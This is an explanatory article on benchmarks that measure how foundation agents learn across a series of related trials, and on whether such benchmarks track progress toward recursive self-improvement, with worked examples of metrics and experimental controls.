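# Benchmarks of learning across trials as a measure of progress toward self-improving AI agents

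## How AI agents learn within a task, across tasks and through training

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the results. Most agent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, score how well an agent does a task. A benchmark of learning across trials instead gives the agent a series of related tasks and measures how much experience with the early ones improves its performance on the later ones. Some researchers propose using such benchmarks to gauge progress toward AI systems that improve themselves. Judging that proposal requires knowing where an agent can keep what it has learned, how long each kind of record lasts, and how a model can learn after its training has ended.

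### Backbone, harness, trial and sequence

The agents discussed here are foundation agents, which means that their decisions come from a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data, usually by having it predict parts of the data from other parts, and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The language model GPT-3 was an early example. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the core of the agent, with planning, tools and memory arranged around it.

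An agent consists of a model, called the backbone, and the software around it, called the harness. The harness consists of the prompts (written instructions), the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. Experimenters can change either the backbone or the harness while keeping the other fixed. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on text games with invented rules. It compared eleven backbones in a single harness, then compared several methods of retaining experience with the same backbone, to trace differences in score to the backbone or the harness.

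Suppose a software company puts a foundation agent on its support desk, and customers write in because their data exports fail. The backbone reads each ticket and decides what to try. The harness lets the backbone look up accounts and run checks, and returns the results. Nearly all these failures happen because an old migration left a permission switched off, but nobody has told the agent this. On the first ticket, the agent may try five fixes before it finds the permission. By the tenth ticket, a competent human technician would check that permission first.

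Each ticket is a trial, which runs from the customer's message to the score for the outcome. The run of tickets is a sequence, and the agent may carry experience from one ticket to the next. The faulty permission is the hidden structure, the regularity that the trials share and that the agent has to infer. Cross-trial learning means doing better on later tickets because of what happened on earlier ones. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), a test suite built on this scheme, lists customer-support tickets as one example of related tasks, alongside the issues in a software product and the experiments in a research area.

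Papers use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses. In *Alchemy* (2021), a potion-mixing game for testing agents that learn how to learn, an episode comprises ten trials, whereas in Li and colleagues' games a trial comprises five or ten episodes. From here on, "trial" means a single attempt and "sequence" means a series of attempts, whichever words the original paper used.

### Three places to keep experience

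The first place is the context, the text that the backbone receives each time the harness calls it. While the support agent works on a ticket, its context holds the customer's message, the steps so far and their results. None of this carries over if the harness starts the next ticket with a fresh context. If the harness instead copies the record of earlier tickets into the new context, the experience lasts until the sequence ends or the record no longer fits.

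Li and colleagues compared these two arrangements. One method discarded the dialogue after every game, while another placed the full record of earlier games in the next prompt and dropped the oldest games only when the record no longer fitted. With Kimi K3 as the backbone, the average normalized score rose by 0.3 points from the early attempts to the late ones under the first method and by 16.9 points under the second. Both methods used the same weights, so the retained record probably explains the gap. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) shows the usual limit on this kind of memory. In most of its runs, foundation models playing Alchemy kept their context through the trials of a sequence, and the experimenters cleared it before the next sequence.

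An agent can also keep experience outside the model, in files. The support agent might write a note ("if an export fails on an older account, check the permission first") or save a short script that performs the check. Li and colleagues review several systems of this kind. Reflexion writes lessons after each attempt, Voyager builds a library of executable skills, and Agent Workflow Memory extracts multi-step routines from successful attempts. Changes to the harness itself, such as a rewritten prompt or new control code, belong in the same store. All of these survive the end of the trial, and they can also survive the end of the sequence and a restart of the machine unless someone deletes them. But a note helps only if the harness brings it back into the context at the right moment. Jiang and colleagues count deciding what to keep and how to retrieve it among the main difficulties in designing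 an agent's memory.

Finally, an agent can learn through changes to its weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. The company could collect a month of tickets and fine-tune the backbone on them, which means training it further on this narrower material. The change lasts beyond every trial and sequence, and any copy of the fine-tuned model has it, even with an empty context and no notes. One common technique, low-rank adaptation, updates less than 1% of the parameters and, according to Jiang and colleagues, typically matches the quality of full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still costs more than writing a note, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities.

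A benchmark's rules determine which of these stores can contribute to a score. Mittal and colleagues hold the weights fixed and let the history of earlier tasks accumulate in the context. Li and colleagues also exclude weight updates, but they allow memory files and prompt changes within a sequence and start each new sequence with no memory of previous ones. A good result on either test therefore shows learning that lasts as long as one sequence. Neither protocol measures whether anything would persist into the following week's tickets.

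### Learning how to learn: the outer and the inner loop

An agent whose weights stay fixed can learn from experience only if those weights already enable it to. The theory of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, explains how the weights acquire this ability. Much of that theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

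An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm is a procedure that people design. It takes a record of experience and returns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe what changes when machine learning produces that procedure as well. There are then two loops. The inner loop takes the trials on one task and returns a policy for that task. The outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts the inner loop, through parameters θ, so that the policies it returns earn more reward. In slightly simplified notation, the outer loop maximizes

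J(θ) = average over tasks of [ G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H) ]

where G(n) is the reward in trial n, with later reward within the trial counting for somewhat less, and H is the last trial of the sequence. K is the first trial that counts. If K is the very first trial, every early mistake costs reward. If K comes later, the agent has some free trials in which to explore, and training favours bolder experiments.

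For the support desk, the outer loop might run over thousands of simulated companies, each with its own hidden fault. The agent would learn to run the informative checks early, keep track of what fixed the problem, and try that first next time, because this method carries over to a new company and a memorized fault would not. The inner loop applies the method to one new company and needs only a few tickets. Beck and colleagues illustrate the difference in speed with an agent that must find an unknown goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. After training on many such goals, it finds a new one within a handful of attempts, while a standard algorithm starting from nothing may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. However, the outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training, and the inner loop it produces may fit the training tasks so closely that it works poorly on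 others.

Two papers from 2016 showed how the inner loop can run inside a network whose weights no longer change. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which passes its internal activity from each step to the next. The network received its observations, its own actions, the rewards and a signal marking the end of each trial, and its activity carried over from one trial to the next on the same task. A slow algorithm trained the weights across many tasks. After training, the weights stayed fixed and the fast learning took place in the activity, which changed with each reward and led to different actions. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the same arrangement and adds that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights, both in how quickly it updates and in how it explores.

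Language models do something similar with text. A model's output depends on both its weights and its context, so changing the context is enough to change what it does. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the paper that introduced GPT-3 with the modern view of this in-context learning as two loops. The outer loop is gradient training over a broad range of tasks, and the inner loop is the use of examples in the prompt. Mittal and colleagues give the example of a number-guessing game in which the agent must find an integer between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 137 or 793. In the first game, the agent repeatedly halves the range and needs nine turns. By the tenth game, with the earlier answers in its context, it can guess one of the two recurring numbers and finish in a single turn. If those answers are deleted from the context, the same model goes back to halving the range.

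A problem that is new to the inner loop may already be familiar to the outer loop. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) makes this point about a network that appeared to generalize to a new problem in its context, though the problem was not new to the algorithm that had trained its weights. This matters for foundation agents because the training data behind a large language model are so broad that outsiders can seldom establish what it has encountered before. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) hold that models built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, learn how to learn without being designed to. They concede that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell how far such abilities amount to genuine meta-learning.

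### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how a team at DeepMind trained both loops at large scale in a setting where it controlled the tasks. The resulting agent, called the Adaptive Agent or AdA, is not a language model. It acts in XLand 2.0, a family of computer-generated 3D worlds that it sees as first-person images. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules by which objects turn into other objects when they meet a condition. Some or all of the rules may be hidden. In a task named Wrong Pair Disappears, no black cube exists at the start. One hidden rule creates it and another destroys the ingredients, so the player has to experiment. Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and AdA keeps its memory when the world resets between trials.

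For the outer loop, the team drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six trials on each. Most randomly chosen tasks would have been too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so an automatic curriculum favoured those on which its predictions of reward were still poor in the last trial, after it had had a chance to adapt. The policy of a smaller, previously trained network guided AdA for the first 4 billion of 100 billion training steps. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in these worlds, while a transformer, which can look back over a long stretch of stored experience, did best.

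The team then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 tasks not used in training. It gave AdA 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials and scored only the last one, as a fraction of the best reward achieved by a copy of AdA fine-tuned on those tasks. The score therefore compares learning in memory with learning in the weights. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but smaller gains continued up to 13, even though training sequences had at most six trials. On Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA spent its early trials trying combinations of objects. After finding the right one, it solved the task more quickly and reliably, and with eight trials its final score was close to the fine-tuned copy's.

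The team also recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-designed tasks. The median score rose with experience for both the people and AdA, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply. The human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, so comparing how high the two scored is less reliable than comparing how quickly they improved.

AdA's failures show how much the inner loop depended on the outer one. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to push two others together, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. When trained on at most six trials, AdA stopped improving after 13; when trained on up to 24 with a longer memory, it kept improving for longer. Its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight, so there was no sign that it gave up early reward to explore. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator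 as the training tasks and combined familiar elements in new ways, so the 80% figure is evidence of adaptation within that family of worlds.

### The idea of recursive self-improvement

AdA got better at each task, but the procedure by which it got better stayed as the researchers' training had left it. Recursive self-improvement would change that procedure too, because a system's changes to itself would make it better at producing further improvements. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Present-day agents do something much more modest when they edit their own harness. Among the systems that Li and colleagues review, EvoTest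 uses the record of earlier attempts to rewrite its guiding prompt and a small program that tracks the state of the game, Agents of Change revises both prompts and agent code, and Meta-TTL goes further by modifying the policy that determines how experience should update the agent. The procedure that proposes such changes is the improver. A support agent that adds "check the permission first" to its own prompt will close tickets faster, but its improver stays the same. If it rewrites the routine by which it draws lessons from tickets, the improver has changed, and a further test is needed to show whether the new routine produces better changes than the old one.

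## Why learning across trials is proposed as the measure of progress

Several research groups treat learning across trials as the ability to watch in foundation agents. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, tested language models on the potion game Alchemy and concluded that benchmarks like it are "crucial" as models improve and the "era of experience" begins. The group works at Google DeepMind, and the revised version of its paper takes the phrase from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by Silver and Sutton (2025). Spelled out, the argument behind such recommendations has four premises:

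1. Useful autonomous agents will meet facts that were not in their training data.
2. Success on a task cannot separate what an agent already knew from its ability to learn.
3. Improvement over a series of trials can separate them.
4. A system that improves itself must learn from its own experience.

The argument that learning across trials is the right measure of progress depends on several premises. Different people hold different ones, and some are much better supported than others.

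### Facts that training did not supply

Silver and Sutton state a strong version of the premise about unfamiliar facts. Language models have learned mostly from what people wrote, and Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, strong models have already learned nearly all they can from that material. It also doesn't include theorems that nobody has proved yet. A system that stops learning can also become poorly suited to its surroundings when hardware breaks, a pandemic changes how people live, or a discovery leads to new technology. Silver and Sutton want agents that operate in one long stream of experience and retain information for months or years. They note that language-based systems have typically retained little or nothing from one exchange to the next.

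*EdgeBench* (2026), a suite of 134 day-long tasks from ByteDance's research group Seed, starts from a more everyday version of the premise. Private records and internal tools never enter the training data, and the documents that do enter it leave out the trial and error that led experts to their results. The support desk's faulty permission is an example of this missing information.

Pretraining may still cover most of what the work requires. The permission is new to the agent, but migrations that break permissions are an old story, and a well-read model may guess at one early. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, provide a rough check on how far general ability goes. They ran personal agents, assistants that serve one user over many sessions, through 26 scenarios in which later tasks draw on an earlier preference, procedure, reference or correction. The harness wiped the context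 between sessions, so anything the agent kept had to sit in files or a memory store. Each test task then ran under two conditions, with and without access to that store, while the prompt, tools and grader stayed the same. Scores run from 0 to 1. For four of the seven backbones, Xue and colleagues report:

| Backbone | Without retained experience | With retained experience | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
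| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 |

(The last column does not always match the subtraction, probably because of rounding.) Xue and colleagues wrote the later tasks to depend on retained information, but the agents still earned about half the possible score without retaining anything. That share would presumably be higher in ordinary work, where fewer tasks depend on the previous one.

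It is also easier to tell an agent a missing fact than to have it learn the fact across trials. When Sawyer and colleagues put the general principles of Alchemy into the prompt, average scores rose by more than when the models had to summarize their own observations after each trial. Similarly, a company that knows about the faulty permission can add a line about it to the support agent's instructions. This narrows the case for cross-trial learning to facts that are missing from training, are not written down where the agent can look them up, and come up often enough to justify the effort of finding them. Work that depends on such facts surely exists, but how much of it there is remains an empirical question.

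### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the claim that success at a task cannot reveal an ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and people reasonably infer that the same person could learn other skills. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it one skill without the ability to acquire others. They can build the knowledge in, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or supply practically unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of it being opened to the public.

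Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition makes allowance for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test departs from that experience. For a single task, his formula comes down to

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

which he averages over possible courses of training and then over tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. He expresses the last three quantities through the lengths of computer programs:

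- Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the starting system already contains.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Repetition counts only while the system is still learning from it.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that performs best in training.

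No general procedure can find these shortest programs, so any practical test has to approximate the formula. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical discussion of Chollet's paper, questions the idea of measuring generalization.

Suppose two agents take over the support desk with the same starting knowledge (the numbers here are invented). By the end of the month, each fixes 90% of failed exports at the first attempt, so a test of skill in the last week ranks them equal. Agent A reached that level after 10 tickets and agent B after 40. Both have a prior of 0.1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and each ticket counts for 0.02 of experience until the agent reaches its final level. Under the definition, agent A scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5, and agent B scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.5. The threefold difference comes entirely from experience, which the test of skill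 does not measure. A third agent, whose developer wrote the fix into its prompt, reaches 90% from the first ticket, but its score is close to zero because it had almost nothing left to work out.

These are reasons not to test skill on tasks that the developers know in advance. They do not establish the need for a learning curve, and Chollet's own benchmark does not measure one. Each task in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The test-taker has three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private, and the score is the fraction of tasks solved. If the tasks are truly new, this score can expose memorization without a sequence of trials. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of ARC, explicitly states that "skill acquisition" in Chollet's sense means inferring a rule within one task,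 not learning over a longer period.

The premise is therefore too strong, but part of it holds. Held-out tasks do not stay difficult. *PotARCin* describes the original ARC as nearly saturated and investigates whether high-scoring systems can reuse a rule on closely related problems. A benchmark that resets the agent after every task also cannot measure whether the agent retains what it learned. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) criticizes standard agent benchmarks for this, and *The Agent's First Day* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests built from isolated, one-shot tasks, which can measure peak performance but not growth.

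### What improvement over trials adds

The case for measuring improvement comes mainly from the people who build cross-trial benchmarks. Mittal and colleagues say that existing test suites cannot measure whether agents improve over related tasks, or why. *rip classic benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, suggests using a run of games as the unit of testing, since that is how people get good at a game. It calls the existing evidence on AI negative but "surprisingly patchy".

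The learning gain is an agent's late score minus its early score. If prior knowledge raises the score by the same amount on every trial, the subtraction cancels its effect. The agent with the fix in its prompt scores 90% both early and late, so its gain is zero, while an agent that improves from 40% to 90% gains 50 points.

There is good evidence that this difference captures something other tests miss. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents with nearly perfect scores on recall tests did poorly when they had to use earlier actions and feedback in later tasks. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), set in the game Minecraft, compares agents that start a task with no earlier experience to agents that have a record from a related task. In tests with wooden tools, average stage completion was 32% without the record and 20% with it. With stone tools,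 it fell from 15% without the record to 5% with it, and in a third family of tests it was 40% either way. Each figure averages only five runs, so the declines may be noise, but there is no sign that having relevant experience helped the agents.

The agent also has to gain the experience during the test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes that many benchmarks give the agent a finished history, such as a conversation log, and then have it answer questions about that history. This tests whether the agent can find information in a record, but it usually cannot show that the agent developed a new ability along the way.

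The subtraction is flawed because prior knowledge does not raise every trial equally. None of the models that Sawyer and colleagues tested on Alchemy improved significantly over the trials of a sequence without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did improve when the prompt explained the game's general principles, but not the particular hidden rules in force. The added knowledge had made them better learners, so it affected their improvement across trials as well as their overall scores. Without that help, Gemini seems to have learned enough during the first trial to do well at once, which left it little room to improve. A learning gain near zero can thus come from an agent that learns nothing or from one that learns very fast. Easier late tasks or luck can also produce a gain, which is why Xue and colleagues compare each agent with the same agent cut off from its records.

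An agent can also learn to do a task with less work while its score stays the same. The support agent that tries five fixes on the first ticket and one on the tenth has learned something valuable, even if it resolves both. *SEA-Eval* (2026) tracks how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, an agent uses on a series of similar tasks. It treats a count that never settles as the true sign that the agent is not learning.

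Customers may not care how much an agent improves across trials. An agent that resolves 85% of tickets from the first day, with zero learning gain, is worth more to most companies than one that climbs from 30% to 60%. Chollet agrees that task performance is the right measure when people only want the task handled as specified. He adds that comparing efficiency makes sense only between systems that reach the same level of skill, which would rule out ranking these two agents by their gains. Li and colleagues report both kinds of measure, using the maximum and mean score for performance and the learning gain and slope for improvement.

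*EdgeBench* separates level and speed with a curve. Averaged over its tasks, the best score an agent has reached after time t closely follows

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how sharply progress bunches together on a logarithmic time scale. Two agents can share a ceiling and differ greatly in t_mid. Because S(t) records the best score so far, it can never fall, and even repeated guessing would push it up. The more telling result is therefore that agents working continuously outperformed agents that made independent fresh starts.

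In the *PAST-Bench* results, Kimi K2.6 had the highest final score of the four backbones and GLM-5.1 gained the most, so which one ranks first depends on the measure. But the margins are only 0.02 and 0.03. Xue and colleagues found that a 0.02 difference in gain between two harnesses was smaller than the variation from run to run, so neither ranking should be given much weight.

### Learning from one's own experience

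The last premise connects learning across trials to self-improvement. Silver and Sutton argue that a system can keep getting stronger only if its source of data gets richer as it does. In their view, any fixed procedure for producing training examples will fall behind, whereas an agent that acts in the world meets harder problems as its abilities grow. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, and its learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Xue and colleagues make a similar argument about personal agents. They write that before an agent can improve the way it learns, it has to manage a simpler loop of spotting useful experience, saving it, finding it again when it matters, applying it correctly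 and revising it when it goes out of date.

This is plausible as a claim about what self-improvement requires. But Silver and Sutton allow the learning to happen by any means, and say in a footnote that an agent may adapt through its weights or within its context. Most cross-trial benchmarks for foundation agents keep the weights fixed. A laboratory could make steady progress by repeatedly collecting its agents' experience and training the next model on it, even if the agents showed no learning gain between training runs. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs are closer to that pattern than to a support agent taking notes. So even if self-improvement requires learning from experience, cross-trial learning with frozen weights is only one form of it.

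Retraining also makes good scores harder to interpret. *EdgeBench* reports that the speed at which frontier agents learn during its tasks has roughly doubled every three months among models released since September 2025. This trend spans several model generations. Developers produced each one with whatever help they had from their models, so faster learning in the newest generation does not show how much the previous one contributed to the improvement.

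One point in the essay supports measuring how much an agent learns from each trial. Experience in the physical world takes time. Trials of a new drug, for example, cannot finish overnight, however well the drug is designed. Silver and Sutton suggest that this delay may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement. If they are right, an agent that learns more from each experiment would be slowed less, and learning per trial would matter more in chemistry or medicine than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in moments.

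### Three conclusions of different strength

"The right measure" can mean at least three things, and they lean on different premises.

The weakest reading is that cross-trial learning is a useful measure to report alongside others. This reading requires only that some valuable work depends on regularities nobody has told the agent, which is the narrowed form of the premise about unfamiliar facts. The premise about task success has to hold only for tests that reset the agent each time. Improvement over trials has to be informative when paired with a suitable comparison, which the results from *PAST-Bench* and *MC-EvoBench* support. The premise about self-improvement is not needed. The recommendation from Sawyer and colleagues is best read this way, because they present their experiments as a complement to benchmarks of complete scientific tasks and say they are interested in how exploration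 works and fails.

Learning across trials is the best single measure of progress only if the first three premises hold in their strongest form: unfamiliar facts dominate useful work, no test of task success can isolate learning, and improvement isolates it cleanly. ARC is a counterexample to the second premise, and the effect of a better prompt on Alchemy scores is a counterexample to the third. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that how fast an agent improves matters more than how well it performs. That is usually not true for a customer choosing a support agent.

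The most ambitious reading takes a high score as a sign that a system is close to improving itself. This reading doesn't need the premise about unfamiliar facts, since a system might improve itself using only familiar ones. It does assume that improvement over trials is a sound measure of learning and that self-improvement requires that kind of learning. Even if both assumptions hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a necessary condition doesn't measure closeness unless the other conditions are already met or tend to be met along with it. Xue and colleagues are careful to call the ability they test "not RSI in its full form", where RSI is recursive self-improvement. Suppose agent B, the slower of the two on the support desk, could rewrite its own improver, and the new improver then wrote a better one. Agent A would still learn the faulty permission in a quarter of the tickets agent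 B needs and would score higher on any cross-trial benchmark, but agent B would be much closer to recursive self-improvement.

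## How to tell whether an agent has learned across trials

Because easier tasks or luck can also raise an agent's late scores, an exact definition of cross-trial learning compares the agent with the same agent deprived of its earlier experience. The amount learned by trial n is

L(n) = E[score on trial n with the record of trials 1 to n − 1] − E[score on trial n without it]

where E is the average over many sequences. The backbone, the harness, the task and the budget for trial n must be the same on both sides. For an agent that learns through its weights, the "record" includes whatever the earlier trials changed in them. When Xue and colleagues ran personal agents with and without their stored notes, they were measuring a difference of this kind.

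Many benchmarks skip the run in which the agent has no record of earlier trials and use the first trial as the baseline instead. This works on average if the tasks come from a single source in random order, because an agent with no memory would then do as well on the last trial as on the first. But the comparison can be badly wrong for a single sequence.

### The number game, worked through

In the number game from Mittal and colleagues, an agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The target is always 137 or 793. An agent that repeatedly halves the range needs about 9 guesses on average and never more than 10. If the two targets are equally likely, an agent that has noticed that only they occur needs one guess half the time and two otherwise, for an average of 1.5.

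The agent can improve without being sure that there are only two numbers. Suppose it tries every earlier answer first and goes back to halving if those fail. In game 2 it has seen one number, which is right half the time. When that number is wrong, the game takes about 10 guesses, so the average is 5.5. The average then falls to 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0 over the next three games, as it becomes more likely that both numbers have appeared.

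The reward for a solved game is 1 − 0.02 × (number of guesses). Mittal and colleagues summarize the rewards r₁ to r_N over a sequence in three ways: the cumulative reward R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, the final reward r_N, and the improvement r_N − r₁. For ten games, the expected values are:

| | Halves the range every time | Tries earlier answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Total guesses | 90 | about 30 |
| Cumulative reward | 8.20 | 9.39 |
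| Final reward | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Last minus first | 0 | +0.15 |

The number of guesses in the last game falls by more than 80%, but the reward rises by only 0.15 because each guess lowers it so little. An agent that knew both numbers from the start would have the highest cumulative reward, 9.70, and an improvement of zero. Cumulative reward therefore doesn't separate what an agent learned from what it could already do.

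A run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much the improvement score can depend on the first and last games. The targets in this version were always 592, 781 or 926, and the model started every game in the published excerpts by halving the full range. The target was 781 in both the first and tenth games, and the model took 5 guesses each time, so the improvement was zero. The target in the ninth game was 592, which took 10 guesses. If the sequence had ended there, the improvement would have been −0.10, with no change in how the model played.

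### Learning gain and learning slope

Li and colleagues make their measures less dependent on single trials. For a sequence of T trials with average scores y₁ to y_T, they define

learning gain = (average of the last k scores) − (average of the first k scores)

where k is 3 or half of T rounded down, whichever is smaller. With five trials, k is 2, and with ten it is 3. The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the whole series:

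learning slope = Σ (t − t̄) y_t ÷ Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the middle of the series. The slope is in points per trial, so it can't be compared directly with the gain.

Averaging has a cost, as three invented agents show:

| Scores on five trials | Mean | Last minus first | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 20, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 52 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
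| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the second row does all its learning from one trial. Its gain and slope are still lower than those of the agent that needs four trials to reach the same level, because its second score of 60 counts as early performance. The mean ranks these two agents correctly but places the agent that learned nothing above both, so the whole curve is needed to tell the three apart.

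Testing an agent that cannot learn gives a rough estimate of the noise in the learning gain, because its gain should be about zero. When Li and colleagues had models discard everything between trials, Claude Opus 5's gain averaged −5.1 points over 20 games, although Kimi K3's was close to zero. A difference of a few points between two methods on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one learns better.

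### Low starts and high ceilings

An agent's starting score also limits how much it can improve. In tests by Mittal and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played sequences of Hangman games, and its average reward rose from about 0.36 in the first game to 0.48 in the last, a gain of 33%. A copy trained on sequences of other games went from about 0.55 to 0.58, a gain of 5%. The trained copy scored higher in both the first and last games, but a ranking by percentage gain would put it far behind.

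Part of the gap comes from dividing by the untrained model's low starting score. But the untrained model also gained more in absolute terms (0.12 versus 0.03) and closed more of the distance to a perfect score (about 19% versus 7%). The trained copy may have learned less from its ten games, or it may have been left with the harder words, and the gains alone don't show which.

The ceiling is easier to see in word ladders, where the player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time. A version of the model trained on that game finished with a reward of 0.93 out of 1 and a gain of 1%, with almost no room left to improve. Mittal and colleagues advise reading the final reward alongside the improvement, so that readers can at least tell when an agent is near the maximum. Some games are so hard that an agent can work out part of the hidden structure and still score nothing, in which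 case its learning would not appear in either number.

### Retrying without learning

Many tests let an agent attempt the same task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and remembers nothing. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.7^k

which is 30% for one attempt, 51% for two, 66% for three, 76% for four and 83% for five. Plotted on a chart, these numbers look like a learning curve, although the fifth attempt has the same 30% chance as the first.

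The benefit of retrying real tasks is hard to predict because an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to learn from several attempts made in parallel, tests an agent without memory on four websites from the WebArena benchmark. The agent succeeded on 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. It failed every try on over a quarter of the tasks and usually succeeded on the rest. If every task had the same 64.3% chance of success, eight independent tries would have solved nearly all of them. *Hippo* concludes that a method for learning from experience has to beat plain retrying under the same feedback and the same definition of success.

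*VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-control tasks, builds this requirement into its protocol. The agent attempts a task once, and if it succeeds, the success counts for every method being compared. If it fails, each method updates its own memory and tries again from the same computer state, with the same number of attempts left and the same step limit. One of the methods retries with no information about the failure. The methods can share the first attempt because there is nothing to learn from yet, and sharing it prevents a lucky start from favouring any of them.

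Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much difference such a control can make in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*. They tested an agent on 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. After a failed attempt, a second agent read the record and revised the first agent's memory. The second agent knew that the attempt had failed but never saw the scoring program. The control agent started with the same memory, shared the first attempt and was also allowed four attempts, but its memory stayed frozen.

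With one attempt and no added memory, the agent solved 30 tasks. With four attempts and a memory that learned, it solved 53, an improvement of 26.4 percentage points. But the control, which had four attempts and a frozen memory, solved 51. The agent solved seven tasks with the learning memory that it failed with the frozen one, and five the other way round. If learning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 77% of the time. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from having four attempts.

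Yu and colleagues also measured success per attempt, which extra attempts cannot raise by themselves. They ran each task four times with the starting memory and four times with the revised one. On the 56 tasks for which the agent had learned a new skill, success per attempt rose from 17.4% to 21.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.9 to +9.8 points, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. On one task they examined more closely, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the revised memory and in 7 with the starting memory. This is good evidence of learning on that task but little evidence of learning on the other 86.

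The best score in a sequence can also be high without any learning. In Li and colleagues' games, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 points with no memory between trials, while its best scores averaged 54.7. The difference of about 23 points comes from variation between attempts, since the model had no memory of earlier trials to learn from.

### Recalled knowledge and unused records

An agent may do better with a record than without one only because the record helps it recall something from pretraining, and this would still count as learning in that comparison. Suppose the support agent fails on two tickets, then recognizes the error message from a well-known migration bug and does better on the third. The first two tickets helped it find knowledge that was already in its weights. This may be what the company wants, but it isn't evidence that the agent can work out something new. Li and colleagues raise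 this objection to benchmarks built on familiar tasks, so they invented the rules of their games.

An arbitrary hidden structure also ensures that the agent can't already know the answer. A model may know binary search, but it can't know from training that the numbers in this sequence are 137 and 793. An experimenter can also give the agent a record from a sequence with a different pair of numbers. If that record helps as much as the right one, the agent has become familiar with the game, its commands and its format, but has not learned the numbers.

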